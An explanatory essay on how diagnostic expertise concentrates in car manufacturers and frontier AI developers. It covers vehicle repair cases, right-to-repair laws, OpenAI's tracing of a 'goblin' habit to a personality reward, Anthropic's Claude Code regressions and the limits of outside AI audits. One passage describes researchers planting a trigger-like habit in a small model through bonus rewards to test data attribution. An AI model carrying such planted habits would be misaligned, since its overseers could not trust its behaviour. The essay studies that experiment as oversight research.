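# Concentration of diagnostic expertise in manufacturers and its effect on independent oversight, in vehicles and frontier AI

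## What does it take to find out what is wrong with a car or an AI model?

Diagnostic expertise is the ability to establish why a system behaved as it did. Repairs, recalls, lawsuits and safety regulation all depend on it, because each needs an account of what caused a failure. When software runs a product, much of the evidence is stored in computer memory, in formats designed by the company that made the product, and that company can end up as the only party able to explain a failure. Vehicle manufacturers have been in this position, to varying degrees, since they began putting computers into cars. Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, may now be in it too. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, sets the cutoff at one year behind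 the best.

### A stalling truck and a model that wrote about goblins

*Case Study* (Diegle, 2023) describes a technician's work on a 2017 Ford F-550 truck that arrived at a workshop with its warning light on and an engine that sometimes stalled, more often when warm. Vehicles like this one contain many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as the engine or the airbags. A premium car may now have more than 150, according to figures in *Vehicle Repair* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. An ECU that detects a fault stores a trouble code and switches on the warning light. The light doesn't identify the fault, so the technician plugs a scan tool into the diagnostic port, a standard socket under the dashboard, to get the code and up to 300 other readings, by Clemson University's count.

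The truck's ECUs had stored three codes for the fuel pump's control module: an open circuit, a fault in the module, and lost communication with it. A dealership had already replaced a fuel pump and reloaded the engine computer's software, without success. The technician tried a control module that he knew worked, taken from another truck, but the engine still stalled. He then called an advice line run by ALLDATA, a company that sells repair information to workshops, and the consultant suggested a connector called C1415, where poor contact was common. The technician wiggled the connectors one after another with the engine running, and the engine died when he reached C1415. He found corrosion and a loose pin, repaired the pins, repeated the test, and drove the truck without trouble.

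A trouble code records where an ECU detected a problem, which may not be where the cause is. The truck's codes were correct, because the module had lost contact, but the cause was some way along the wire. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* says that the information a car stores lets a technician "accurately find and fix the problem", but that leaves out the work of tracing the problem from the code to its cause.

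AI models raise the same kind of question. A language model calculates its text from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its staff checked the model for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

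Having located the symptom, OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause in the training records. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a task, a scoring rule (the reward) grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Goblins also appeared where nobody had selected Nerdy. During training, the habit grew in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the researchers concluded that it had spread from one setting to the other, probably helped by later training on the model's own earlier answers. They inferred this spread from the two rates rising together, and OpenAI is suitably cautious about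 it, writing that "the evidence suggests" it.

Outsiders had noticed the goblins too. Before OpenAI published its explanation, Gizmodo reported that the instructions for Codex, the company's programming tool, emphatically forbade talk of such creatures, and a Google employee posted search results showing the word in his own chat logs. Outsiders could see the goblins and the instruction against them, but nothing available to them pointed to the cause, a reward for a personality that OpenAI had by then withdrawn.

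### Six things a diagnosis needs

Both investigations drew on the same six things: the system itself, records of what it did, tools to read them, documentation of normal behaviour, skilled people with enough time (and, for AI, computing power), and freedom to report the result. GAO lists only information, data and tools for a repair workshop, because it assumes that the workshop has the car and that the mechanic may tell the owner what is wrong with it. People investigating an AI model cannot assume either access to the model or freedom to report. Lacking any one of the six can block a diagnosis, even for the company that built the product.

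An investigator needs access to the system itself. The Ford technician could shake a wire and watch the engine, but access to an AI model can be partial. Black-box access, which every paying customer has, only lets someone send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. An investigator may also want checkpoints, saved copies of a model from particular points in its training, which can show when a behaviour first appeared. The investigator must also be examining the system that has the fault. In spring 2026 customers of Anthropic complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had become forgetful. One cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), an internal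 experiment and an unrelated display change hid the bug from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

Even a developer can lack the records it needs to diagnose a fault, as Anthropic did in 2025. One of three faults that August sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests for one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which kept them from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the fault. Reports from users helped to fill the gap.

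Tools and documentation are hard to separate in practice. In Motor Age's *The snowball effect* (2022), the technician Chris Martino describes diagnosing a 2017 Cadillac with heavy steering and a dashboard full of warnings. His general-purpose scan tool showed communication codes from all over the vehicle. He knew from experience that such tools could set off codes on these trucks, so he switched to General Motors' own tool, and the codes narrowed to one internal network. He needed the wiring diagram to make sense of his measurements on that network. It showed a 120-ohm resistor at each end, and two such resistors in parallel give 1/(1/120 + 1/120) = 60 ohms, so a healthy network should measure 60. Martino's readings varied between 0 and about 1,500. He split the circuit in the middle and got a healthy 120 ohms on one side (one resistor) and the erratic reading on the other. He kept testing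 along the faulty side until he found a burnt connector at a seat belt.

Nobody has drawn a wiring diagram of that kind for a frontier model. The substitute is a baseline of the model's earlier behavior. OpenAI knew that mentions of goblins had increased because it could count them before and after a launch.

Skilled people matter most where a test gives no clear answer. Brandon Steckler, who trains technicians, warns in Vehicle Service Pros' *Solving a misfire mystery on a high-mileage Ford Transit* (2024) that failing a fuel injector test proves a fault, but passing doesn't prove the injectors work, because the test can miss a bad spray pattern. Anthropic also learned that a passed test can miss a problem. For several weeks it tested an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its answers short, and saw no harm. When it later removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of tests,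 one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

Time and computing power also limit diagnosis in AI. The most direct way to prove that certain training samples caused a behaviour is to remove them, train the model again and see whether the behaviour goes away. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers planted a habit of answering one nonsense word with another. Reinforcement learning alone did not plant the habit, but during that training the researchers gave a bonus reward to some of the answers that showed it. Retraining without the rewarded samples lowered their measure of the habit by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing the same number of other samples at random changed nothing. These were early runs, which the researchers could not fully check afterwards. The method needs complete training records and a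 second training run, and for a frontier model hardly anyone except the developer could supply either. Lighter examinations are expensive too. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more.

An audit here means an outside party's examination of a model or developer against a claim or standard, and auditors may not be free to report what they find. The Ford technician's findings appeared in a trade magazine, but an AI auditor usually works under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. An auditor who finds the cause of a problem but is not allowed to disclose it helps the developer, perhaps a good deal, but leaves regulators and customers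 uninformed.

### Access is not the same as expertise

The car cases suggest that outsiders need more than access. The owner of a 2003 Ford Explorer, in another *Case Study* by Diegle (2023), had the car, the trouble code and a reasonable idea of what the code meant, which was a misfire in cylinder five. The owner replaced the ignition coil, and the engine ran worse. The consultant who advised the workshop saw a second code next to the first and guessed at once that the owner had swapped two nearly identical plugs that sit side by side. In the F-550 case, the dealership failed even though it would normally have had Ford's own tools and information, and the useful hint came from someone on the telephone who did not have the truck in front of him.

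Access and expertise do reinforce each other, however. That consultant knew about C1415 because poor contact there was a common problem, and people learn which problems are common by seeing many trucks or talking to others who have. Expertise in turn makes access useful, since an investigator has to know which connector to wiggle or which record to ask for. OpenAI gained new tools for auditing its models from the goblin investigation. An outside researcher who read the published account learned what happened but didn't gain the tools or the practice. If that happens often enough, a gap in access becomes a gap in skill, which opening the records later will not close quickly.

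### Who depends on the answer

The outsiders who need a diagnosis fall into three groups with different purposes. Owners and their repairers want to find a cause they can fix quickly and at an affordable price, and state laws and industry agreements give them some access to manufacturers' information. The closest equivalents in AI are the people and businesses that use a model, but they cannot repair it and can only reword their requests, complain or stop using it. Regulators and courts want a cause that will stand up as evidence. They can often compel a company to hand over records, but the records are of limited use if nobody on their side can interpret them. Independent researchers look for faults that no one has reported yet, and they usually have neither legal powers nor a customer's claim on the company.

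All three deal with a company that knows more than they do. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things that matter to the other, who cannot check them. Brundage and colleagues point out that in such a market, a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one can make the same claims for less, and the buyer cannot tell them apart.

The Claude Code complaints of 2026 show this asymmetry. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (the steps in which the model reads or edits files and runs commands), and found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Boris Cherny of the Claude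 Code team answered one detailed analysis by explaining that a change that hid the model's reasoning from view did not affect the reasoning itself. On April 23, Anthropic announced that it had found three causes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the instruction to be brief. Each had affected different users on different dates, so from outside they looked like one vague decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judges that the symptoms Laurenzo reported fit the three causes closely, though the company's account does not confirm every claim she made.

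A determined outsider could establish that something had changed, and Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repair possible. Finding the cause required the company's release history and internal tests. Some users suspected that Anthropic was degrading its models to save scarce computing power, and Anthropic replied that it never degrades them on purpose. That may well be true, since a company intent on concealment would hardly have published three of its own mistakes. But no one else had the records to confirm or contradict Anthropic's account of the faults or of its motives, so the company was in effect the judge of its own product.

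Companies have legitimate reasons for restricting access. GAO notes that researchers have shown how hackers could compromise many vehicles at once through telematics, the radio link between a vehicle and its manufacturer's servers, and that an intruder might gain control of the steering. Brundage and colleagues accept that deep access to a developer's systems could expose trade secrets and weights to theft, and that some details, such as how a model might help make a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish. Records of what a model did also contain what its users wrote, so sharing them raises privacy concerns. But a company that simply prefers not to be examined can give the same reasons, so it makes sense to ask in each case whether a narrower restriction would be enough. All eight manufacturers that GAO interviewed had concerns about open access to telematics data, yet all eight said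 they could provide the necessary access through their own closed systems. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, holds that cybersecurity should not be a reason to limit who can carry out repairs. For AI, Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate team examines the other side's confidential papers in a "clean room" and keeps them from the people who could exploit them.

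## How did electronics move fault diagnosis from the workshop to the vehicle manufacturer?

For much of the twentieth century, vehicle manufacturers had little diagnostic information to withhold. Mechanics found most faults by listening, looking and touching, with a few simple tools, and they learned to do this through practice. Electronics has since moved much of that skill to the manufacturers, although a clean-air rule of the 1990s returned some of it to independent workshops.

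### Diagnosis by ear

In *Dial Gauge versus Senses 1–0*, Krebs (2014), a historian of technology, used German trade journals, company archives and interviews with six former mechanics to reconstruct how mechanics diagnosed engines by ear. Apprentices trained for three years or more. They learned to tell the steady purr of a healthy engine from the broken rhythm of one with a bad cylinder, and to notice whether a noise came with every turn of the engine or every second turn, which could mean a broken fuel pump. To find where a noise came from, they held a screwdriver, a metal rod or a stethoscope against the engine. Apprentices had to learn the sounds alongside someone who already knew them, because books helped little and even experts disagreed over which noise was "pinging" and which was "knocking".

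In the 1920s, German motorists as well as mechanics diagnosed cars by ear, as Krebs shows in *Sobbing, Whining, Rumbling*, and a 1932 manual gave motorists 29 pages of audible faults. In the 1930s, mechanics won legal protection for their trade, and only holders of a master's certificate could open a workshop. Krebs argues that this shut motorists out of diagnosis. Rules about who counts as an expert can evidently concentrate expertise even without electronics.

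Manufacturers tried early on to move diagnosis from the mechanic to an instrument. In 1934 Ford sold 5,450 "Laboratory Test Sets" to American dealers, and in 1936 about 24,000 mechanics passed the exam in using them. Krebs takes these figures from Kevin Borg, a historian of the American trade, who interprets the sets as an attempt to shift authority from the mechanic to "an impressive-looking instrument". Motorists distrusted mechanics, and manufacturers hoped motorists would trust the instrument's readings. Many mechanics were reluctant to use the sets because the readings did not fit the way they worked.

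Volkswagen went further in 1971 with a computer that took a mechanic through 88 checks. It did 22 of them itself and printed a record of everything the mechanic did. The company promised flawless diagnosis but acknowledged in an internal report that mechanics had to repeat the work by traditional methods. The computer passed engines as sound even when compression (the pressure in the cylinders) differed by half from one cylinder to another. Volkswagen's board kept the system to protect the company's image and quietly discouraged motorists from using it.

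German mechanics could leave such equipment unused until electronic fuel injection made it impossible to diagnose faults by ear. Bosch introduced a system with 25 transistors in 1967, and by the late 1970s more than ninety models had its electronic injection. Stricter emission limits in the United States and Europe drove the development. Krebs calls these systems "sealed black boxes", which mechanics needed special devices to test. He concludes that the electronics gave manufacturers and workshop owners more control over mechanics.

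### Private codes and a standard port

The Christian Science Monitor's *The electronic 'smart car' isn't coming -- it's here* described the new kind of repair in April 1981. A "check engine" light came on, a mechanic connected a special tool to the car's computer, and a coded number appeared on the dashboard. The mechanic needed a service manual to find out what the number meant. A study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that dealerships had the most highly skilled mechanics, and predicted that dealers would be among those who gained from growing complexity. Customers nevertheless rated dealers below independent garages. NHTSA had estimated in 1978 that motorists lost about $20 billion a year on car repairs in general, more than half of it through incompetent, unnecessary or fraudulent work. Better equipment could help motorists even if it also moved expertise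 towards the manufacturer.

*Overview of On-Board Diagnostic Systems Used on 1991 California Vehicles* (1991) explains that California required on-board diagnostics from the 1988 models onwards to speed up the repair of faults that raised emissions. But each manufacturer designed its own system. BimmerLife's *Diagnosing Problems With Brains and Electronics* (2025), written by someone with decades of experience working on cars, calls this "a nightmare" because often only the dealership had the code reader. Some cars didn't need one. The owner of a 1993 Plymouth Voyager could get a fault code by turning the ignition on and off in a set pattern and counting the flashes of the warning light, but then had to find out what the code meant.

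The second generation of the system, OBD-II, made the port and some of its communication standards public. Manufacturers began to introduce it in 1994, and the California Air Resources Board required it on all models from 1996. According to the trade magazine Auto Service World, engineers from manufacturers, toolmakers, the repair trade and government agencies agreed on one connector, a choice of communication protocols and one set of test modes, so that a single tester could read any car. Owners could soon do this themselves. Scientific American's *The Car Doctor Is In* reviewed a $90 device that worked with any car sold in the United States after January 1, 1996.

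This transferred diagnostic power away from manufacturers, but only to a limited extent, because its purpose was clean air. OBD Innovations' *On Board Diagnostics (OBD) Background History* notes that manufacturers only have to send emissions data through the port. Most also use the port to diagnose and program everything else in the car, and they can choose their own formats for this.

Cars then gained more electronics that the standard did not cover. Premium cars had about 100 ECUs in 2011, and even a cheap car may now run almost 100 million lines of code, according to figures GAO collected. These ECUs share networks, so a fault in one place can cause symptoms in another, as the burnt seat-belt connector did in Chris Martino's Cadillac. The California Air Resources Board has proposed a newer protocol for cars from model year 2027. It would allow many more fault codes and make general-purpose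 tools more useful, but, like the existing standard, it is for emissions faults.

### A diagnostic session, step by step

Suppose a car arrives at an independent workshop after a bump in a car park. Its engine misfires, and a dashboard warning shows that automatic braking is off.

The technician plugs in a scan tool, which requests the stored codes from each ECU it can reach. The engine's ECU returns P0305. The P stands for powertrain, meaning the engine and transmission. According to the repair website AA1Car, the 0 marks a standard code and the 3 marks an ignition problem or misfire. The last two digits, 05, identify cylinder five. Any basic tool can display this code, because its meaning is public.

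The radar sensor behind the bumper has its own ECU, which returns a code whose second character is 1. The manufacturer defines what this code means, so the workshop's tool can translate it only if the toolmaker has those definitions. Sometimes the tool cannot reach the ECU at all. One technician told GAO that a general-purpose tool could not read the tyre pressure system. Another technician could not use such tools on one manufacturer's newer vehicles and had to use the manufacturer's own tool.

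Next the technician needs to know how the radar should behave and how to test it. All eight manufacturers that GAO interviewed sell this information to independent workshops through subscriptions lasting from a day to a year. Seven of them also supply it to companies that combine information on many brands. At this step, the price is more likely to be an obstacle than a manufacturer's refusal to provide the information.

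To find the cause of the misfire, the technician watches live data, the readings that an ECU sends while the engine runs, and sees that cylinder five is misfiring. The technician swaps that cylinder's ignition coil with its neighbour's, and the misfires move with the coil, so the coil is bad. This diagnosis requires nothing from the manufacturer beyond what the emissions rules require it to provide. The radar's readings, however, come in the manufacturer's own format, so the technician again depends on what the toolmaker has been able to obtain.

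The readings suggest that the radar is dead, and the technician wants to run its self-test to be sure. The test requires sending a command into the car, but many recent cars block such commands with a secure gateway, a computer that filters messages between the diagnostic port and the car's internal networks. Typically a tool can still read codes, but it needs authorisation to clear them or operate a component. The technician logs in to an account, the tool contacts a server over the internet, and the server returns a digital credential that the gateway accepts. The manufacturer controls who can get that credential. A workshop may be unable to run the test because it has no account or subscription, because its toolmaker has no agreement with the manufacturer, or because the connection is down.

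When a workshop replaces a radar that has failed its test, the technician still has to register the new one, which means recording the change in the car's other ECUs and often loading software for that particular car. Three independent workshops told GAO of cases in which they could not reprogram a car's electronics to accept a replacement part. Bill Hanvey, head of the Auto Care Association, which represents the independent parts and repair trade, gave Congress similar examples (*Testimony of Bill Hanvey*, 2026). He said that one new model needs a reset with a dealer's code after its battery is changed, and that another car's repair took more than three months because the workshop could not program the tailgate motor it had installed. He did not name the models, so the examples are hard to check.

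Finally, the technician has to calibrate the radar so it measures from the right direction. Depending on the car, this means placing targets at exact distances in front of it, or driving it while the tool runs a routine. The manufacturer supplies the procedure, but the workshop has to supply the space, the equipment and someone who can use it. Ten of the 14 independent repair representatives GAO interviewed thought technicians without the equipment or training might be unable to do such work. Two dealerships also complained about the cost.

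### Why manufacturers lock some functions

Manufacturers have good reasons to lock some of these steps. Hackers could take over the steering, and someone who can register a new key can steal the car. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data* (2024) lists two further arguments from manufacturers, that outside access could lower the quality of repairs and that it could violate their intellectual property. The worry about quality has some basis, because federal law requires mechanics to be certified only for work on air conditioning, but this applies equally to mechanics at dealerships.

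NHTSA supports independent repair, but in 2023 it urged vigilance wherever outsiders would be able to write to a vehicle's systems or execute commands. That concern justifies a lock on the radar's self-test, which is a command, but gives much weaker grounds for withholding the meaning of the radar's trouble code, which a workshop only reads. Data leaving a car carries less risk than a command going in, a difference Hanvey overlooks when he argues that sending repair data to workshops must be safe because manufacturers already send vehicle data to paying third parties. His proposal that independent workshops work under the same security rules as dealers is more convincing.

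### Diagnosis by radio

Telematics lets a manufacturer start the diagnosis before anyone plugs in a tool. Almost all 2023 models sold in the United States send some data to their manufacturers, according to the companies that GAO interviewed. These data may include the trouble code behind a warning light. A dealership with access to the data could diagnose the fault at the owner's request while the car was still at home, whereas an independent workshop would have to wait for the car. The manufacturer can also alert the owner and recommend a nearby dealer, which worried ten of the 14 independent repair representatives.

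In February 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published the report *My Car, My Data*. In it, the group accuses manufacturers of using telematics to steer owners towards dealers, according to CollisionWeek's *Report Finds Vehicle Manufacturers Restrict Independent Repair Shop Access to Telematics Data* (2026). One of the report's examples, cited in Collision Repair Mag's *Suspicions Confirmed*, is the use of vague alerts about a problem, sent straight to the owner's phone. According to iFixit's account of the report, *Your Car Is a Smartphone With Wheels*, dealerships get detailed data in real time, while independent workshops get it late, in part, or for a fee.

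That is hard to reconcile with what manufacturers told GAO. Six of the eight said they gave dealerships no telematics data, and the other two said they gave independent workshops similar access. All eight said that repairs didn't require the data because the port supplied everything needed, and 11 of the 14 independent representatives agreed. The manufacturers were describing their own conduct, and practice may have changed since the interviews in 2023 and early 2024. On the other side, PIRG and iFixit campaign for access laws, and examples of vague alerts don't establish how many dealerships receive live data. The charge of steering could be true even if dealers receive no data, because a manufacturer can still send owners to them.

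PIRG also reports that repair costs have risen 44% in five years and warns that less competition will push them up further. The Congressional Research Service examined price rises up to 2023 and considered market power as a possible cause. It also considered the cost of added sensors and software, and the pandemic, which made new cars scarce and kept older ones on the road. The 44% rise therefore can't be used to measure the effect of data restrictions.

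Manufacturers now carry out some safety recalls by sending new software to the car. Four representatives of independent repair shops feared that manufacturers would start doing ordinary repairs the same way. GAO points out that dealerships would lose this work too. If this happens on a large scale, mechanics at both independent shops and dealerships will see fewer of these faults and learn less about them.

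### How often independent workshops get stuck

GAO searched for research published between January 2018 and May 2023 and found too little to draw broad conclusions about limits on repair. It relied mainly on interviews with 51 organisations and companies, including the eight manufacturers. The 14 independent representatives were ten trade associations and only four workshops. Most interviewees on both sides said that independent workshops had generally had what they needed since 2014, but nine of the 14 described limits on particular data, sometimes only for certain brands.

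GAO also read all 238 complaints that workshops and others had filed with the industry's dispute body between December 2020 and June 2023, and searched more than 260,000 safety complaints to NHTSA. It found possible cases of blocked repairs but did not try to count them and could not tell how common they were. The 238 complaints are very few for a country with more than 265,000 independent workshops, by Hanvey's figure, but mechanics who have already lost time to a blocked repair may not want to spend more on filing a complaint.

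The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, studied repair restrictions across many industries in *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress based partly on its 2019 workshop. According to GAO's summary, the FTC credited vehicle manufacturers with expanding repair choices, but relayed concerns that they could reduce those choices again by restricting telematics data. FTC officials later said that the number of relevant consumer complaints was limited, but that such complaints are hard to identify because people may not use the expected terms.

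Trade surveys show much more trouble. Hanover Research surveyed 407 people who worked at independent workshops for the Auto Care Association's *Limited Vehicle Data Access Is the Top Issue Facing Independent Repair Shops* (2024). It found that 63% had difficulty with routine repairs every day or every week, and 51% sent up to five vehicles a month to a dealer because of limited data access. Among the routine problems, 34% named error messages from the tool or the car, and 29% named a message to see the dealer. The association's 5% margin of error is about right for chance variation in a random sample of 407, but the association doesn't say whether people with a grievance were more likely to answer. It is campaigning for Congress to pass an access law, and the memo ends by asking readers to join the campaign.

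Its cost estimate also needs care. The 2024 memo estimates that data limits cost independent *workshops* $3.1 billion a year. In his testimony two years later, Hanvey cited a 2024 survey, apparently the same one, for a cost to *consumers* of "upwards of $3 billion". These costs differ because when a workshop sends a car to a dealer, the workshop loses the whole job, but the customer loses only the difference in price and some time.

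In the second round of the survey, in March 2026, Hanover Research questioned more than 500 people. Chung (2026) reports in *Repair Shop Trends Amidst a Challenging Consumer Environment* that about half of the vehicles arriving at independent workshops needed programming, and that about a third of those out of warranty involved some difficulty accessing data. The workshops presumably still fixed many of these vehicles.

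Independent workshops remain in business. Hanvey puts their share of repairs on out-of-warranty cars at more than 70%. GAO found that businesses other than dealerships consistently received about 70% of all spending on cars after their sale between 2014 and 2023, although that includes car washes and products from hardware stores. From 2014 to 2022, independent repairers' revenue grew about 43%, and dealerships' revenue from service and parts grew 45%. If manufacturers had been shutting independents out of repair in general, independents' revenue should have grown much more slowly than dealerships'. The revenue figures could still hide a shift of the hardest diagnostic work to dealerships, because they don't separate network faults from brake jobs.

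### Locked out, or short of training and equipment?

Chung writes that workshops may send cars to dealers because they lack digital access, not expertise. No doubt that happens, but his respondents named the high cost of parts, equipment and technology as their greatest challenge. They also have trouble finding skilled technicians, and they commonly run into software bugs, incompatible equipment and slow procedures when they program vehicles.

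A workshop may be unable to make a repair because it lacks money or training, or because the manufacturer withholds something it needs. One owner told GAO that his workshop had lacked the experience to repair electric vehicles and had solved the problem by training 20 technicians. Dealerships have the manufacturer's information but can also lack skill and equipment. An industry study that GAO cites found that more than half of them were not fully ready to service electric cars. But training does not help when a manufacturer refuses the authorisation to register a part.

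Price is harder to classify. Auto Care Association (2025) cites an independent workshop that spent more than $400,000 in a year on education, equipment and facilities. In the association's 2024 survey, 45% of respondents said that at least once a month a repair required a manufacturer's tool they considered too expensive, at upwards of $2,400 on average. A dealership mostly needs the tools for the brand it sells. An independent workshop that repairs ten brands may need ten tools and ten subscriptions, at prices the manufacturers set. It may reasonably pay for access to the brands it sees every week and send other cars to a dealer. A survey may then count those cars as cases of restricted data, although the workshop could have bought access. The workshop's technicians also get no practice on those brands.

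## Have repair laws given independent workshops the means to diagnose?

Repair laws have given independent workshops most of what they need to diagnose a car through its diagnostic port, but much less access to data that the car sends wirelessly or to functions that require a manufacturer's login. Each law addressed the complaints that workshops had at the time, and manufacturers were often selling cars with newer restrictions before the law took full effect.

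### Clean air and the comparison with dealers

The US Congress first required manufacturers to share diagnostic information in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. A car with a failed oxygen sensor pollutes until someone repairs it, and many cars are repaired outside dealerships, so independent workshops needed the information too. The amendments ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require a diagnostic system with a standard connector in new cars and light trucks. The system had to let anyone read the emissions diagnostics without an access code or a device that only the manufacturer sold. Manufacturers also had to give independent repairers the information needed for emissions repairs, and could not withhold it as a trade secret if their dealers already had it.

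Later repair laws copied this comparison with dealers. It lets a workshop obtain a document because a dealer has it, without proving a need for it. The comparison doesn't help workshops when a manufacturer keeps a job for itself. Most of the manufacturers told GAO that dealers get no telematics data. If that is right, equal treatment doesn't entitle independent workshops to any.

The EPA enforces the 1990 law and has leverage because a manufacturer can't sell a model without the agency's emissions certificate. Workshops therefore don't have to sue anyone, but the law covers only emissions.

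### The Massachusetts law and the national agreement

Massachusetts extended the idea to the rest of the car. Its legislature passed a repair law in the summer of 2012, too late to take a stricter version off the November ballot, and about 86% of voters approved that version. In 2013 the legislature merged the two. The merged law required manufacturers to sell owners and independent workshops the same diagnostic information and tools that dealers got, on fair and reasonable terms. From model year 2018, their cars also had to work with a standard interface to an ordinary computer, so a workshop would need only one interface for all brands, although it would still have to pay for each brand's software. The state's attorney general could pursue violations as unfair trade practices.

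Manufacturers did not want a different law in every state, so in January 2014 their two associations signed a memorandum of understanding with two groups from the independent repair and parts trade. The manufacturers offered the main Massachusetts terms nationwide, and in return the repair groups agreed to stop campaigning for more state laws.

No regulator enforced the agreement. A workshop that could not get information had to complain to the manufacturer first and could then go to a dispute panel that the signatories had set up. It had to work out what information it was missing and pursue the complaint while a customer waited for the car. A workshop would find it particularly hard to ask for a dealer's code or a document it had never heard of.

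The law and the agreement both excluded telematics, with a narrow exception for repair information that dealers received and workshops could not get through their tools. The exclusion mattered little when few cars sent data. In 2023 the manufacturers' association, by then called the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, renewed the commitment with two partners. Fleet Maintenance's *OEMs and aftermarket clash over competing Right-to-Repair bills* identifies them as the Automotive Service Association, whose members include thousands of independent workshops, and the Society of Collision Repair Specialists. The Auto Care Association, which had signed in 2014 under an earlier name, did not join and instead campaigned for a law.

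### Massachusetts tries to open the radio link

In November 2020, 74% of Massachusetts voters approved a second ballot measure, according to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*. The measure required access to a car's diagnostic systems to be standardised and available without the manufacturer's authorisation. It also required cars with telematics, from model year 2022, to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". Owners would see their car's mechanical data in a mobile app and could share it with a workshop, which could also send commands to the car if a repair required it. If a manufacturer refused access, the owner or workshop could claim three times their losses or $10,000, whichever was more.

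The Alliance sued within weeks, arguing in the case now called *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Campbell* that federal vehicle safety law overrides the state's. It also objected that nobody had built such a platform. The measure gave no one the job of designing a standard for every brand. Subaru and Kia responded to the measure by switching off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts, which deprived their customers of services such as remote starting without helping workshops.

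NHTSA first sided with the manufacturers. In June 2023 it told them that federal law overrode the measure and that they should not comply, because a hacker who got into an open platform could command many cars at once from far away. After protests from repair campaigners and members of Congress, NHTSA declared strong support for the right to repair in an August letter to the state, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. It now thought that manufacturers could comply through a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which would give a workshop the same data but require an attacker to be near each car. Manufacturers would still have needed time to develop this safer method.

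Judge Denise Casper dismissed the lawsuit in February 2025. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, she read the law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law. The Alliance warned of "potential security risks" and objected to the attorney general's suggestion that manufacturers could disable telematics, the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Judge dismisses final right-to-repair law challenges* reported. The objection to disabling telematics was reasonable, because doing so would comply with the law's wording but defeat its purpose. Secure Repairs (2025), a coalition of more than 400 security specialists that campaigns for repair, does not share the Alliance's fear of hackers and joined a brief defending the law on appeal.

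The First Circuit heard the appeal on February 3, 2026. According to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026), at least one judge was "troubled" by aspects of the law, and the court urged both sides to seek a technical solution together. The attorney general refused three weeks later. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports the reasons given: the attorney general had no power to amend a statute, and mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory". The court had still not ruled in late August, nearly six years after the vote.

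### Maine puts someone in charge

About 84% of Maine's voters approved a similar law in November 2023. It addressed one weakness of the Massachusetts measure by providing for an independent body to run the shared access system. The Alliance sued in January 2025, arguing that the law violated manufacturers' right to due process and that federal law overrode it, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The case then paused while a working group and the legislature considered changes.

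In January 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 1228, which would have considerably changed the text voters approved. In April she signed LD 2211, which Bigelow and Wilson describe as leaving the duty to share telematics data largely intact. The new law sets up a commission to oversee compliance, clarifies that independent workshops must get the same data as dealers, and gives manufacturers until September 1, 2027 to provide the platform. In August the Alliance told the court it would continue its lawsuit. Maine is also in the First Circuit, so the Massachusetts ruling will probably decide much of the case.

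These are the only two states with repair laws for cars. The law firm Faegre Drinker counted 13 states with some kind of repair law in July 2026, but the laws in the other 11 cover products such as electronics, wheelchairs and farm equipment.

### Two rival bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced the Right to Equitable and Professional Auto Industry Repair (REPAIR) Act three times since 2022, most recently in February 2025. The Auto Care Association supports it. The manufacturers back a different proposal, the SAFE Repair Act, which the Automotive Service Association helped write. That proposal still had no sponsor in Congress in early 2026. According to Fleet Maintenance, their main provisions compare as follows.

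| Subject | REPAIR Act | SAFE Repair Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information and tools | Owners and independent workshops get the same access as dealers | Owners and workshops get what they need for a proper repair |
| Vehicle data | Equal access includes data sent by radio; strict limits on use and sharing | Access stops at data needed for repair; privacy and security safeguards |
| Control of the repair | Manufacturers may not use technical or legal barriers to keep work in their own networks | Owners may insist that a workshop follow the manufacturer's recommendations |
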